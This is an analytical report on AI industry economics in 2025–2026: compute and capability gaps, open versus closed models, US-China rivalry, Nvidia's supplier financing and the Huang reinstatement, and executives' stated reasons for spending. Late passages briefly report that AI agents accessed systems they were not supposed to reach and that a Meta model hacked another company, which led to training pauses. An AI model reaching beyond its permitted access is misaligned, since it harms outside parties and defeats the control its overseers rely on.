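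GPT-5 is the best-known example of a model that improved on its predecessor without a larger training run. It scored 150 on Epoch's index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, yet Epoch thinks GPT-5 took less compute to train. GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pre-training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch's explanation is that by 2025 OpenAI could gain more per dollar from post-training, the later stage in which it taught models to reason through problems, so it applied its new post-training method to a smaller model. Epoch expected training runs to grow again once OpenAI had scaled up post-training, so GPT-5 doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering.

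The differences between companies are even larger. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 include estimates of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The scores below come from the same data, so they differ slightly from those in the September table.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
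| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

xAI used about eight times as much training compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and got a slightly lower score. Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot matched Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. These ratios are rough, because Epoch calls its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. DeepSeek's two models are a cleaner comparison, since one company trained both with almost the same amount of compute. The later one scored 4.3 points higher after six months. The frontier rises by about 7 points in six months, so better methods and data may account for a good part of its progress. The uncertainty around each score is several points, however, and a single pair of models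 can't establish a rate.

A cheap training run may also depend on an expensive one by another developer. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and can read about techniques that others discovered by trial and error. Counting only the follower's training compute then leaves out much of what was spent learning how to build such a model. Anyone with more chips can also apply the same improved methods on a larger scale.

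### How soon open models catch up

A company can't control a technology for long if others can soon match it. The best-measured followers are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch found in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or by 8 points on its index.

Those two figures don't quite agree. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gap of similar size. The likely reason is that an open model is closest to the frontier on the day it is released, then falls behind until the next one appears. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older,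 but Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead of both on the version of the Artificial Analysis index used then.

The delay is longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on its own set of cyber tests. The tests differ, so this doesn't mean the gap had widened again.

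Benchmarks may make open models look closer to the leading closed models than they are. Epoch reports some evidence that open-model developers tune more aggressively for popular tests, and a model tuned this way may do worse on unfamiliar work than its scores suggest. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. In agentic tasks, a model carries out a series of steps with limited supervision.

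### What a short lead is worth

A lead of only a few months limits what a company can charge. If it doubled its prices, many customers could switch to a slightly weaker model or wait a few months for one as good. Some already pay far less for a model with the same benchmark score. In September, GLM-5.3-Flash matched GPT-5.6 Terra on the Artificial Analysis index at 18% of the cost per task.

Companies also lose the lead often. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped its index for about a year after March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. This is decent evidence that today's spending has not already given one company lasting control. A company that fell behind in 2023 or 2024 could still catch up.

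It is weaker evidence about the future. Someone who downloads a free model still needs enough chips to run it. Open models also exist only because their developers choose to publish them. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the new Qwen4-Max as available only through Alibaba's own service. If other Chinese developers did the same, customers would still have several suppliers, but nobody could download a recent model and keep it.

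A four-month lead could also grow much larger if the leader's models speed up its research. Suppose the leader and a follower both improve by 14 points a year, with the follower four months behind. The gap stays at about 5 points. If the leader then uses its best model to double its pace while the follower's pace stays the same, the gap after a year is about 19 points, and the follower needs 16 months to reach the leader's current level.

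The follower can prevent this if the same methods or models soon speed up its own research, so the outcome depends on whether the leader releases the model that gives it the advantage. Public benchmarks can't settle this, because they mostly cover released models.

There are signs that AI is speeding up research, though they are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month, but greater use doesn't necessarily mean faster discoveries. In November, METR, a group that tests AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next twelve months and called the risk of still faster acceleration significant. But METR described its estimate as subjective, and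 readers largely can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A short lead can matter even without any acceleration if the leader uses it quickly, as in the scenarios for AI-enabled coups. But a leader can't keep a dangerous ability away from others for long. In Epoch's tests, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, at about $1,000 per attack.

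### The United States and China

The gap in money between American and Chinese AI companies is much larger than the gap between their models. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in compute at about ten to one and the American lead in capability at about seven months.

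The table compares four Chinese developers with three American companies that were behind the leaders on 1 September. The last column shows the number of months between each model's release and the release of the first model with at least the same ECI score.

| Developer | Country | Model | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
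| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 7 |

DeepSeek and Meta had practically the same score. Tiny differences in score can change how many months behind a company appears to be. If DeepSeek's model had scored 0.2 points lower, it would have been eight months behind instead of six. Z.ai's row also understates its position, because GLM-5.3 is missing from the data. Epoch's data doesn't include Xiaomi. On the Artificial Analysis index in early September, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored only 26, about half the leaders' score, but no model offered that level of performance for less. Xiaomi has since replaced that model.

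If compute alone determined capability, China would be further behind. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 20 months. A country with a tenth of the compute would be about 20 months behind, not four to seven. Distillation, published research and skilled engineers probably explain much of the difference. The way each country divides its compute might also explain much of it, since American companies have more paying customers to serve.

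Chinese models are closer to the leading American models on some tasks than on others. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking, although it did better than GLM-5.2. The Decoder suggests that the reason may be distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The company's model can pick up abilities that appear in those answers, but may miss abilities that the stronger model's developer blocks. Overtaking a leader this way is also hard, because the leader's model has to produce the answers first.

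Chinese developers must also work around the American export ban on Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The shortage is real, though Liang had an interest in better access to chips.

The bans also make Chinese companies' spending a poor measure of their ambition, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants may spend little while trying as hard as it can to catch up. The small gap in scores doesn't prove that the bans have failed, since there might be no gap without them. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's efficient training could be partly a response to the shortage of chips, though companies with plenty of chips also have good reason to save compute.

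Transformer argues that a lead of seven months still matters, because it gives the American government and companies time to strengthen their defences before others have the same capabilities. That gives a government a reason to care about being ahead, but it doesn't explain why Meta or Amazon builds data centres. The American companies compete most directly with one another, and the two leading American labs were closer to each other than either was to any Chinese rival. The American companies might well spend as much if Chinese AI companies didn't exist.

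The figures therefore suggest that American and Chinese companies are competing, with the Chinese companies close behind. They don't show a spending race between the two governments. That would require evidence that one government's plans led the other to pay for more compute, or to pay sooner. Export controls are better evidence of rivalry between the governments, because the United States is giving up chip sales to slow China down. But the US government could want to keep advanced chips from China for military reasons without trying to make American companies build faster.

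## Outside funding and the share sell-off of November 2026

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, so they now rely partly on lenders and investors to pay for their data centres. The gap could widen. LaC News24, an Italian regional news site, reports a Bank of America estimate that the hyperscalers' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Their own businesses would still cover about 86% of that spending. Neoclouds and AI labs depend much more on outside money because they have no advertising or retail profits to draw on.

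### Bonds, shares and project debt

| Source of money | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $218 billion | January–September 2026 |
| Alphabet's share sale | $85 billion | Announced in June 2026 |
| Meta's sale of common and preferred shares | $37.5 billion | October 2026, with most of the cash due by November 2027 |
| Meta's planned gradual share sales | $60 billion | 2027 |
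| Blue Owl Capital's financing for Meta | $27 billion | Before October 2026 |
| Equipment financing for Anthropic by three banks and Blackstone | $63 billion | Announced in October 2026 |

The bond total is the least certain of these figures. LaC News24 gives no source for it, and the site's claim that big technology companies will borrow at about 11% in 2027 is hard to believe, since CoreWeave, a much weaker borrower, paid 9.625% in June. IEEE Techblog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*, a post drafted with ChatGPT, cites forecasts that the same five companies will sell $220 billion to more than $250 billion of bonds in all of 2026. At the pace of the first nine months, the companies would sell about $290 billion, so the two sources agree only if bond sales slowed in the autumn. Both cite a Goldman Sachs forecast of about $400 billion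 for 2027.

Capital Brief's *Meta considers AI equity raise in Google's wake* reports that Alphabet first sought $80 billion from a share sale, then sold more to meet investor demand. It calls the deal the largest of its kind ever. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) still described the $85 billion sale as a plan in November, so part of it may not have been completed by then.

MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) reported that Meta announced a $35 billion offering on 26 October as part of a $95 billion plan. Meta then sold slightly more, $25 billion of common shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Picks Up $3B Stock In Meta's Equity Offering*. But it sold the common shares through forward agreements, which fix the terms now and deliver the cash later. Meta intends to collect that cash by 19 November 2027,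 according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Launches $35B Stock Offering, Plans Another $60B Program In 2027*. Only the money from the preferred shares, about an eighth of the enlarged $97.5 billion plan, was therefore likely to reach Meta at once.

With project debt, unlike an ordinary company bond, a separate company typically borrows to build a data centre or buy chips, and repays the loan from the rent. The lenders care mainly about the tenant's contract. Edwin Wilches of the investment firm PGIM says in *Nvidia's AI financing machine may survive Huang, but with less risk appetite* (2026) that "our repayment depends solely on assets and contracts".

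Weaker borrowers were struggling to find lenders before November. According to CNA's *Nvidia turmoil marks the end of easy money for the AI trade*, Miriam Wheeler of Goldman Sachs said the market had expected about $60 billion of high-yield bonds (those issued by riskier companies) for AI in the autumn, but that a month had passed without a new deal.

### How Nvidia supports CoreWeave

Some of the outside money comes from chip sellers. In supplier financing, a seller invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys the seller's products. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them out. Nvidia owns about 10% of CoreWeave, according to Ha in *Global AI industry faces 'Nvidia taper tantrum'*. In September 2025, Nvidia also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through April 2032, in an order worth $6.3 billion. The order works partly as a guarantee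 to lenders, because Nvidia will pay for some of the servers if nobody else does.

Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a neocloud and promises to rent any capacity that customers don't. Lenders add $9 billion, and the neocloud spends all $10 billion on Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia records as revenue. If outside customers rent every chip, their rent repays the lenders, Nvidia's promise costs it nothing, and the financing has only let the neocloud start sooner. If customers rent only half the chips, Nvidia must pay rent on the rest, and much of its revenue came from chips that customers didn't need. Nvidia's sales look the same in both cases until the rent falls due.

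CoreWeave seems closer to the case with real customers. Nvidia's order is about 6% of the $98.8 billion in undelivered business CoreWeave had signed by March 2026, and Meta, one of CoreWeave's largest customers, has its own advertising income. The amount Nvidia eventually pays for unsold capacity will be better evidence, because large payments would mean CoreWeave had built more than outside customers wanted.

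A supplier's support can also make a customer look stronger than it is. According to *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, Nvidia rented its own chips back from some customers to show lenders that those companies had solid contracts. Such contracts are not proof of demand from anyone other than Nvidia.

According to the same article, Nvidia offered neoclouds these incentives because Google and AMD were offering similar ones and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, didn't want to lose market share. This competition fits the definition of a race better than most of the spending figures do, although it is between chip designers rather than AI labs. Huang also told his finance team in August that Nvidia faced a glut of chip wafers and memory that it had committed to buying. A glut would give Nvidia a reason to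 help customers pay for chips they couldn't otherwise afford, even while cloud companies say they can't meet demand.

Nvidia's support for the industry goes far beyond CoreWeave. Bank of America analysts estimated that by August 2026 Nvidia had invested $70 billion in AI companies and provided $230 billion of guarantees. Nearly half of the guarantees came from a single promise to back as much as $105 billion of financing for an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease. Nvidia pays nothing on a guarantee as long as the borrower keeps up its payments. But if demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia could lose chip sales and have to pay on its guarantees just as its investments lost value.

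In August, Nvidia also announced a $500 billion financing plan with six investment firms, partly to answer criticism that it was funding its own sales. Nvidia promised to guarantee no more than 25% of the financing. Ha writes that the plan had supplied no money after three months.

### Chip companies as Meta's shareholders

Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of Meta's new shares and AMD agreed to buy $1 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta*. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had initially expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $5 billion in total, on the same terms as other investors.

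These purchases are too small to explain Meta's demand for chips. The Free Press Journal values Meta's February orders at about $50 billion from Nvidia and $60 billion from AMD, although Asianet Newsable notes that Meta and Nvidia did not disclose a price. On those figures, the $4 billion is less than 4% of the two orders combined.

AMD's earlier offer to Meta could be worth much more. AMD gave Meta the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares in stages, as it had done with OpenAI. The price was one cent per share, according to Fortune (2026). If Meta bought all the shares and they were worth $200 each, it would gain about $32 billion, which would reduce the effective cost of the chips from the reported $60 billion to about $28 billion.

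### From the October results to Huang's return

US share prices reached a record on 6 October 2026. On 29 October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together lost about $900 billion in market value, according to Business Standard. Alphabet's 13% fall accounted for $500 billion of that. Amazon fell 7% and Meta 6%, while Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, barely moved.

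Investors had reasons to sell besides spending. Growth in Alphabet's search revenue had slowed from 17% to 12% in one quarter, as users read AI answers instead of clicking on links. Meta's shares fell on 29 October, eight days after it published its results, so the fall was not a first reaction to them. Meta's sale of new shares three days before the fall may have worried investors, because new shares reduce each existing shareholder's stake.

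Huang resigned on 12 November, after reports about his personal relationships raised national-security questions. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. On 17 November she said that Nvidia would keep supporting AI companies but examine deals more strictly. Nvidia's quarterly results, published the same day, showed that data centres provided about 93% of revenue, according to Gulf News. The board's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

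The sell-off got worse on 20 November, when the Nasdaq fell 5.28% after news that the US securities regulator was investigating Nvidia's accounting. By that evening Nvidia's shares were 47.5% below their October peak, and the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its record, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Nvidia's shares closed 31% higher at $165.05, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report in the Times Leader. The gain recovered about a third of the fall from the $239.24 peak. The same report puts the Nasdaq's rise at 6.5%, which Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang’s Return Gives NVDA Stock Biggest Single-Day Gain Since 2003* rounds to 7%.

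### The government's part in the decision

*Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026) quotes Nvidia's board as saying it had received input from "senior levels of United States government". President Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement. According to a New York Times account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026), Vice President Vance spoke to Huang and worked to obtain two assurances that the board needed: that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat, and that Huang did not face criminal charges. Bloomberg reported that the board did not consult Nvidia's senior managers.

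Accounts differ on how much the intervention mattered. Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Huang has denied that the president pressured the board, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Trump also said directors were easy to convince once the share price was falling, and that the market's decline had "probably" affected his own decision. The board may have been responding to its shareholders as much as to the White House.

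House committees questioned Huang for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. By the next day, Congress was also examining the administration's role in his return, according to the Associated Press article *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*. Nvidia's board has continued its own investigation.

### What the share prices can show

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn and how risky they think it is. Nvidia's shares rose on Monday 23 November, although its products and customers were the same as on the previous Friday. The main news was who would run the company. Most of the day's gain went to other companies. The stockbroker Peter Schiff put the gain across the US market at roughly $3 trillion, and Gulf News estimates that Nvidia gained $900 billion to $1 trillion, which would leave about two-thirds of the increase to other companies.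 CoreWeave's shares rose by about a quarter.

This is good evidence that investors saw much of the AI sector as tied to Nvidia, and Nvidia as tied to Huang. Bond prices suggest that Nvidia's financing was part of the reason. By mid-November, the yield on bonds that CoreWeave issued in June at 9.625% had risen to nearly 15%. At that rate, $1 billion of new debt would cost CoreWeave about $54 million more a year. Nvidia's existing promises to CoreWeave had not changed, but bond investors told CNA that Huang's successor might make fewer new ones.

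Investors who bought shares on Huang's return may have expected more support from Nvidia than he planned to give. He had already begun to restrict that support, pausing some deals in August. At a conference in Berlin in October, he told neocloud executives that they would need upfront payments from customers to get Nvidia's chips.

Investors also learned from the news on 23 November that the White House would intervene when an important AI company was in trouble, so some may have bought shares because they expected further help. Others may have bought simply because prices had fallen for seven days. Any of these explanations could be true even if someone other than Huang could run Nvidia well.

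Economists usually try to isolate the effect of such news by subtracting the movement of the whole market. Suppose CoreWeave's shares normally rise 2% when the Nasdaq rises 1%. With the Nasdaq up 6.5%, they should have risen 13%, so a rise of 24% would leave 11 percentage points for the news of Huang's return. But the Nasdaq rose largely because of that news, so the subtraction removes part of the effect. Without the subtraction, the estimate would include the effect of anything else that lifted the market that day.

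The fall is even harder to explain than the rebound. Interest rates were rising, and opponents of data centres had done well in the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress. Analysts also worried about tighter limits on chip sales to cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in the same month, and some funds may have sold other technology shares to take part. The market for risky AI bonds had stalled in late September, weeks before Huang resigned. Between 6 October and mid-November, CoreWeave's shares fell 45% and Nebius's fell 57%. But both companies rely heavily on debt and would have suffered from higher interest rates even if Huang had stayed.

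The falling share prices also don't show whether AI companies are racing. If one lab lost funding, seeing whether its rivals slowed down or sped up could help to test that, but the November turmoil affected the whole industry at once. Planned spending remained far larger than the money in doubt. The UBS analyst Tim Arcuri estimated that a pullback by Nvidia could remove $50 billion or more of financing, which is about 7% of the capex that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta forecast for 2026. Barclays analysts expected the risks to slow and narrow the expansion rather than stop it.

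### Who gains power when builders need funders

A company that needs outside money has to persuade funders that its plans make sense. Lenders can require it to sign customers before construction starts, and public shareholders receive financial reports that a private owner could keep secret. This dependence on funders limits what the head of a lab or a neocloud can do alone.

However, a company can sell shares without giving investors much say. Meta plans to include a new class of non-voting shares in its $60 billion programme. Buyers of those shares could sell them or refuse to buy more, but they could not vote against Mark Zuckerberg's plans.

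Scarce funding also gives the largest companies an advantage. Alphabet and Microsoft can pay for much of their construction themselves and borrow cheaply for the rest. Before Huang's return, Morgan Stanley's Joseph Moore expected Nvidia's $500 billion plan to favour large, established companies, mostly hyperscalers. If higher interest rates stop a neocloud from building, a lab that wants to avoid the big clouds has one fewer place to rent. In November, for example, Nscale was still negotiating with Nvidia and others over financial backing for a $45 billion data centre for Anthropic.

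Nvidia's investments can also support new competitors. Nvidia was close to investing in Thinking Machines Lab, which develops open models and has little revenue. Such companies might not survive without Nvidia's money, so its support can make the market for models less concentrated while increasing Nvidia's influence over who competes in it.

Nvidia can also attach conditions to its chip sales. It has asked data-centre customers to provide at least 51% of their services under future contracts to clients outside China, according to a Financial Times report relayed by LaC News24. In Berlin, Huang told the neocloud executives that he could give all their capacity to Elon Musk instead. That may have been bluster, but it would be risky for a neocloud to test the threat when it depends on Nvidia for chips, investment and help with loans.

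The government's intervention adds to the concern about concentrated power, because so much of the industry depended on the board of one company, Nvidia. Trump got the outcome he wanted without owning the company or passing a law. Congress can still investigate how he did it, and Democrats plan to question members of his cabinet after they take control in January.

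## What AI executives say about why they spend

AI executives, who each have something to gain from being believed, mostly give three reasons for their spending: they are afraid of being late, customers want more than the companies can supply, and they expect very powerful AI soon.

| Speaker | Audience | Reason given | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet, July 2024 | Stock analysts | Investing too little is the bigger risk | Investors' patience with rising capex |
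| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, September 2025 | Podcast listeners | Being late is worse than wasting money | Investors' patience, and recruits who want plenty of chips |
| Amy Hood and Satya Nadella, Microsoft, October 2025 | Investors | Demand exceeds capacity | Confidence that new data centres will fill up |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, February 2026 | Podcast listeners | Very powerful AI is close, but overbuying could be fatal | A reputation for being more careful than rivals |
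| Pichai, July 2026 | Investors | Cloud customers want AI computing | Confidence that the spending is paying off |

None of the executives was under oath. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about facts, but a chief executive's view of which risk is greater is an opinion, which is hard to prove false.

### The fear of being late

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, the Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the big cloud companies might have built too much by the following year. Pichai, the chief executive, answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said that Alphabet could use surplus infrastructure elsewhere in its business for years, and that failing to invest "to be at the front" would have much worse consequences.

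The point about surplus infrastructure would hold even without rivals, since a company with other uses for idle servers can justify building more. Being at the front does depend on rivals, but Pichai may not have meant having the best model. Earlier in the call, he said that models were "all kind of converging" on similar basic capabilities, and that the hard work was turning them into useful products.

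Overbuilding was also cheaper then. Alphabet spent $13 billion on capex that quarter, about 25% of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026. Pichai was also counting on the equipment having a long useful life, which now looks less certain. Dubach points out in *AI Capex Arms Race* that Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was changing so fast.

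Zuckerberg went further in a September 2025 podcast interview, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025). He said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If Meta built for superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) to arrive in five years and it arrived in three, he said, the company would be "out of position" on the most important technology.

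Whether that is a good bet depends on how likely superintelligence is to come early and how much Meta would lose by building late. The quoted remarks give neither number, and someone who can pick both can justify almost any budget. Suppose building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and building late costs Meta some amount *L* if it comes early. With a 25% chance of early arrival, building early pays if 0.25 × *L* is more than 0.75 × $200 billion, so *L* must be above $600 billion. With a 5% chance, *L* must be above $3.8 trillion.

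If *L* is only the profit Meta loses by launching products later than it could have, the argument works without any competitors. But Meta is racing if *L* includes what it would lose because Google or OpenAI got there first. The phrase "out of position" suggests that *L* includes at least some of that loss, which makes this one of the clearer public statements of a racing motive.

Zuckerberg had to consider recruits as well as shareholders. Meta was offering researchers multi-million-dollar packages to join its new superintelligence lab, and researchers choosing between labs want to know they will have enough chips.

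Dubach thinks this fear keeps boards spending, because a company that slows down is betting that AI will matter less than its competitors believe. But the competitors can all be wrong. Telecom companies in the 1990s built networks on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. By 2001, only 5% of the installed fibre capacity was in use.

### Customers who are waiting

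Microsoft explains its spending as a response to demand. Hood, its finance chief, said at the start of 2025 that demand for cloud services exceeded capacity. *Meta revenue soars, but so do AI expenses* (Nusca, 2025) reports that in October 2025 she expected the shortage to last through the fiscal year ending in June 2026. She was still describing a shortage in October 2026.

Azure's growth rose from 40% to 48% over that year, so customers did take up the new capacity. This suggests the shortage was more than a convenient excuse for spending, even though it kept lasting longer than expected. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a broader reason in October 2025, when he said the company was investing more "to meet the massive opportunity ahead", which includes future customers.

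Pichai's emphasis changed as Alphabet's sales grew. In the July 2026 *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that cloud revenue had risen 82%, "powered by strong demand for AI infrastructure and AI solutions". Two years earlier, Google Cloud had just passed $10 billion in quarterly revenue, and Sandler's question assumed that the industry was catching up with demand.

His motive may not have changed. Executives naturally give the reason they can best support with numbers, and Alphabet didn't have these numbers in 2024. Alphabet's early capex increases were therefore more of a bet than its later ones, whether the bet was on future customers or on keeping up with rivals.

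### Amodei's bankruptcy arithmetic

In a February 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most detailed account of how a lab decides what to buy. He had a hunch that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. Patel asked, in effect, why he wasn't buying far more compute if he believed that.

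Amodei answered with an example. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Labs have to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, so he could have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match that forecast. But if revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

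A small error in the forecast could leave the lab hundreds of billions of dollars short. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, leaving the lab $750 billion a year short. If revenue took an extra year to reach $1 trillion, the shortfall would be $900 billion. Amodei therefore planned for "hundreds of billions, not trillions" and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

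When Amodei wondered aloud whether $1 trillion a year of compute was much better than $300 billion, Patel replied that it was if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain" but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. By Amodei's account, a rival's spending does affect how much compute is worth buying, but the risk of bankruptcy limits how far a lab can go to match it.

He was more direct about research, saying that a lab that stopped training new models would "fall behind" and lose its customers. He expected companies to "compete to push their research budgets up". He also expected only three or four companies to survive at the frontier, as in cloud computing, because entry is so expensive. Investors would like that forecast, since he thought that competition among so few companies would leave each of them some profit.

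Anthropic had just closed a $30 billion funding round, which gave Amodei another reason to sound prudent. He said some other companies seemed to have "not written down the spreadsheet" and were doing things because they sounded cool. The Decoder took this as a likely criticism of OpenAI.

Anthropic's later contracts are broadly consistent with what he said. The $70.7 billion it must pay in the year from September 2026 is a small fraction of the $1 trillion he ruled out. Anthropic signed much larger deals after February, but its revenue also grew faster than in his example. His example had revenue growing tenfold a year from $10 billion in January, which would have brought it to an annual rate of about $42 billion by mid-August. Annualized revenue in the third quarter was more than $67 billion, so customer demand alone could explain the larger deals.

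His account of how labs divide their compute fits less well. He said demand decides the split. In his simplified example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers, and makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is higher than expected, serving customers takes compute from research and profits rise. If demand is lower, research gets the spare chips and the lab loses money.

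In the first half of 2026, Anthropic devoted at least two-thirds of its compute spending to training, research and its own use of Claude while customers were waiting. Management seems to have chosen that split rather than letting customer demand determine it.

### The calls for a slower pace

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination between labs in democratic countries, and eventually an international arrangement that would include authoritarian governments.

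Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

Zuckerberg, by contrast, had called concentration the biggest AI risk in an August essay, written days after a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). In September he said it was "quite dangerous" for labs to hold back advanced models, and that he worried more about a few labs having control than about wide access (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*).

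He was promoting Meta's new personal agent at the time, and Meta was behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, someone who fears that a few rivals will control AI has a reason to build his own, so that fear can also motivate spending. Meta's spending reduces concentration by adding a competitor at the frontier, but it also adds compute to a company that already owned more than a tenth of the world's AI compute.

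OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some training in 2026. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the company paused some of the training that prepares its models for release for two weeks in August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and in late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Pauses are better evidence of a company's motives than essays are, because they delay its work. But these pauses followed incidents in which AI agents had accessed systems they were not supposed to reach, and even a company determined to win would stop training that might lead to attacks on outsiders.

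### Whether the spending changed

The big compute commitments did not shrink after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft still had their full reported value in November. In October, Alphabet and Amazon kept their capex forecasts, Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Microsoft attributed its lower figure to late deliveries. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX grew by as much as $36 billion between the September draft of its prospectus and the October filing. Anthropic made or amended these agreements between May and October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so at least some of the changes came after the essay.

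The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed $500 billion of compute deals among the reasons to doubt Anthropic, along with its heavy use of compute to speed up AI research. According to Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace.

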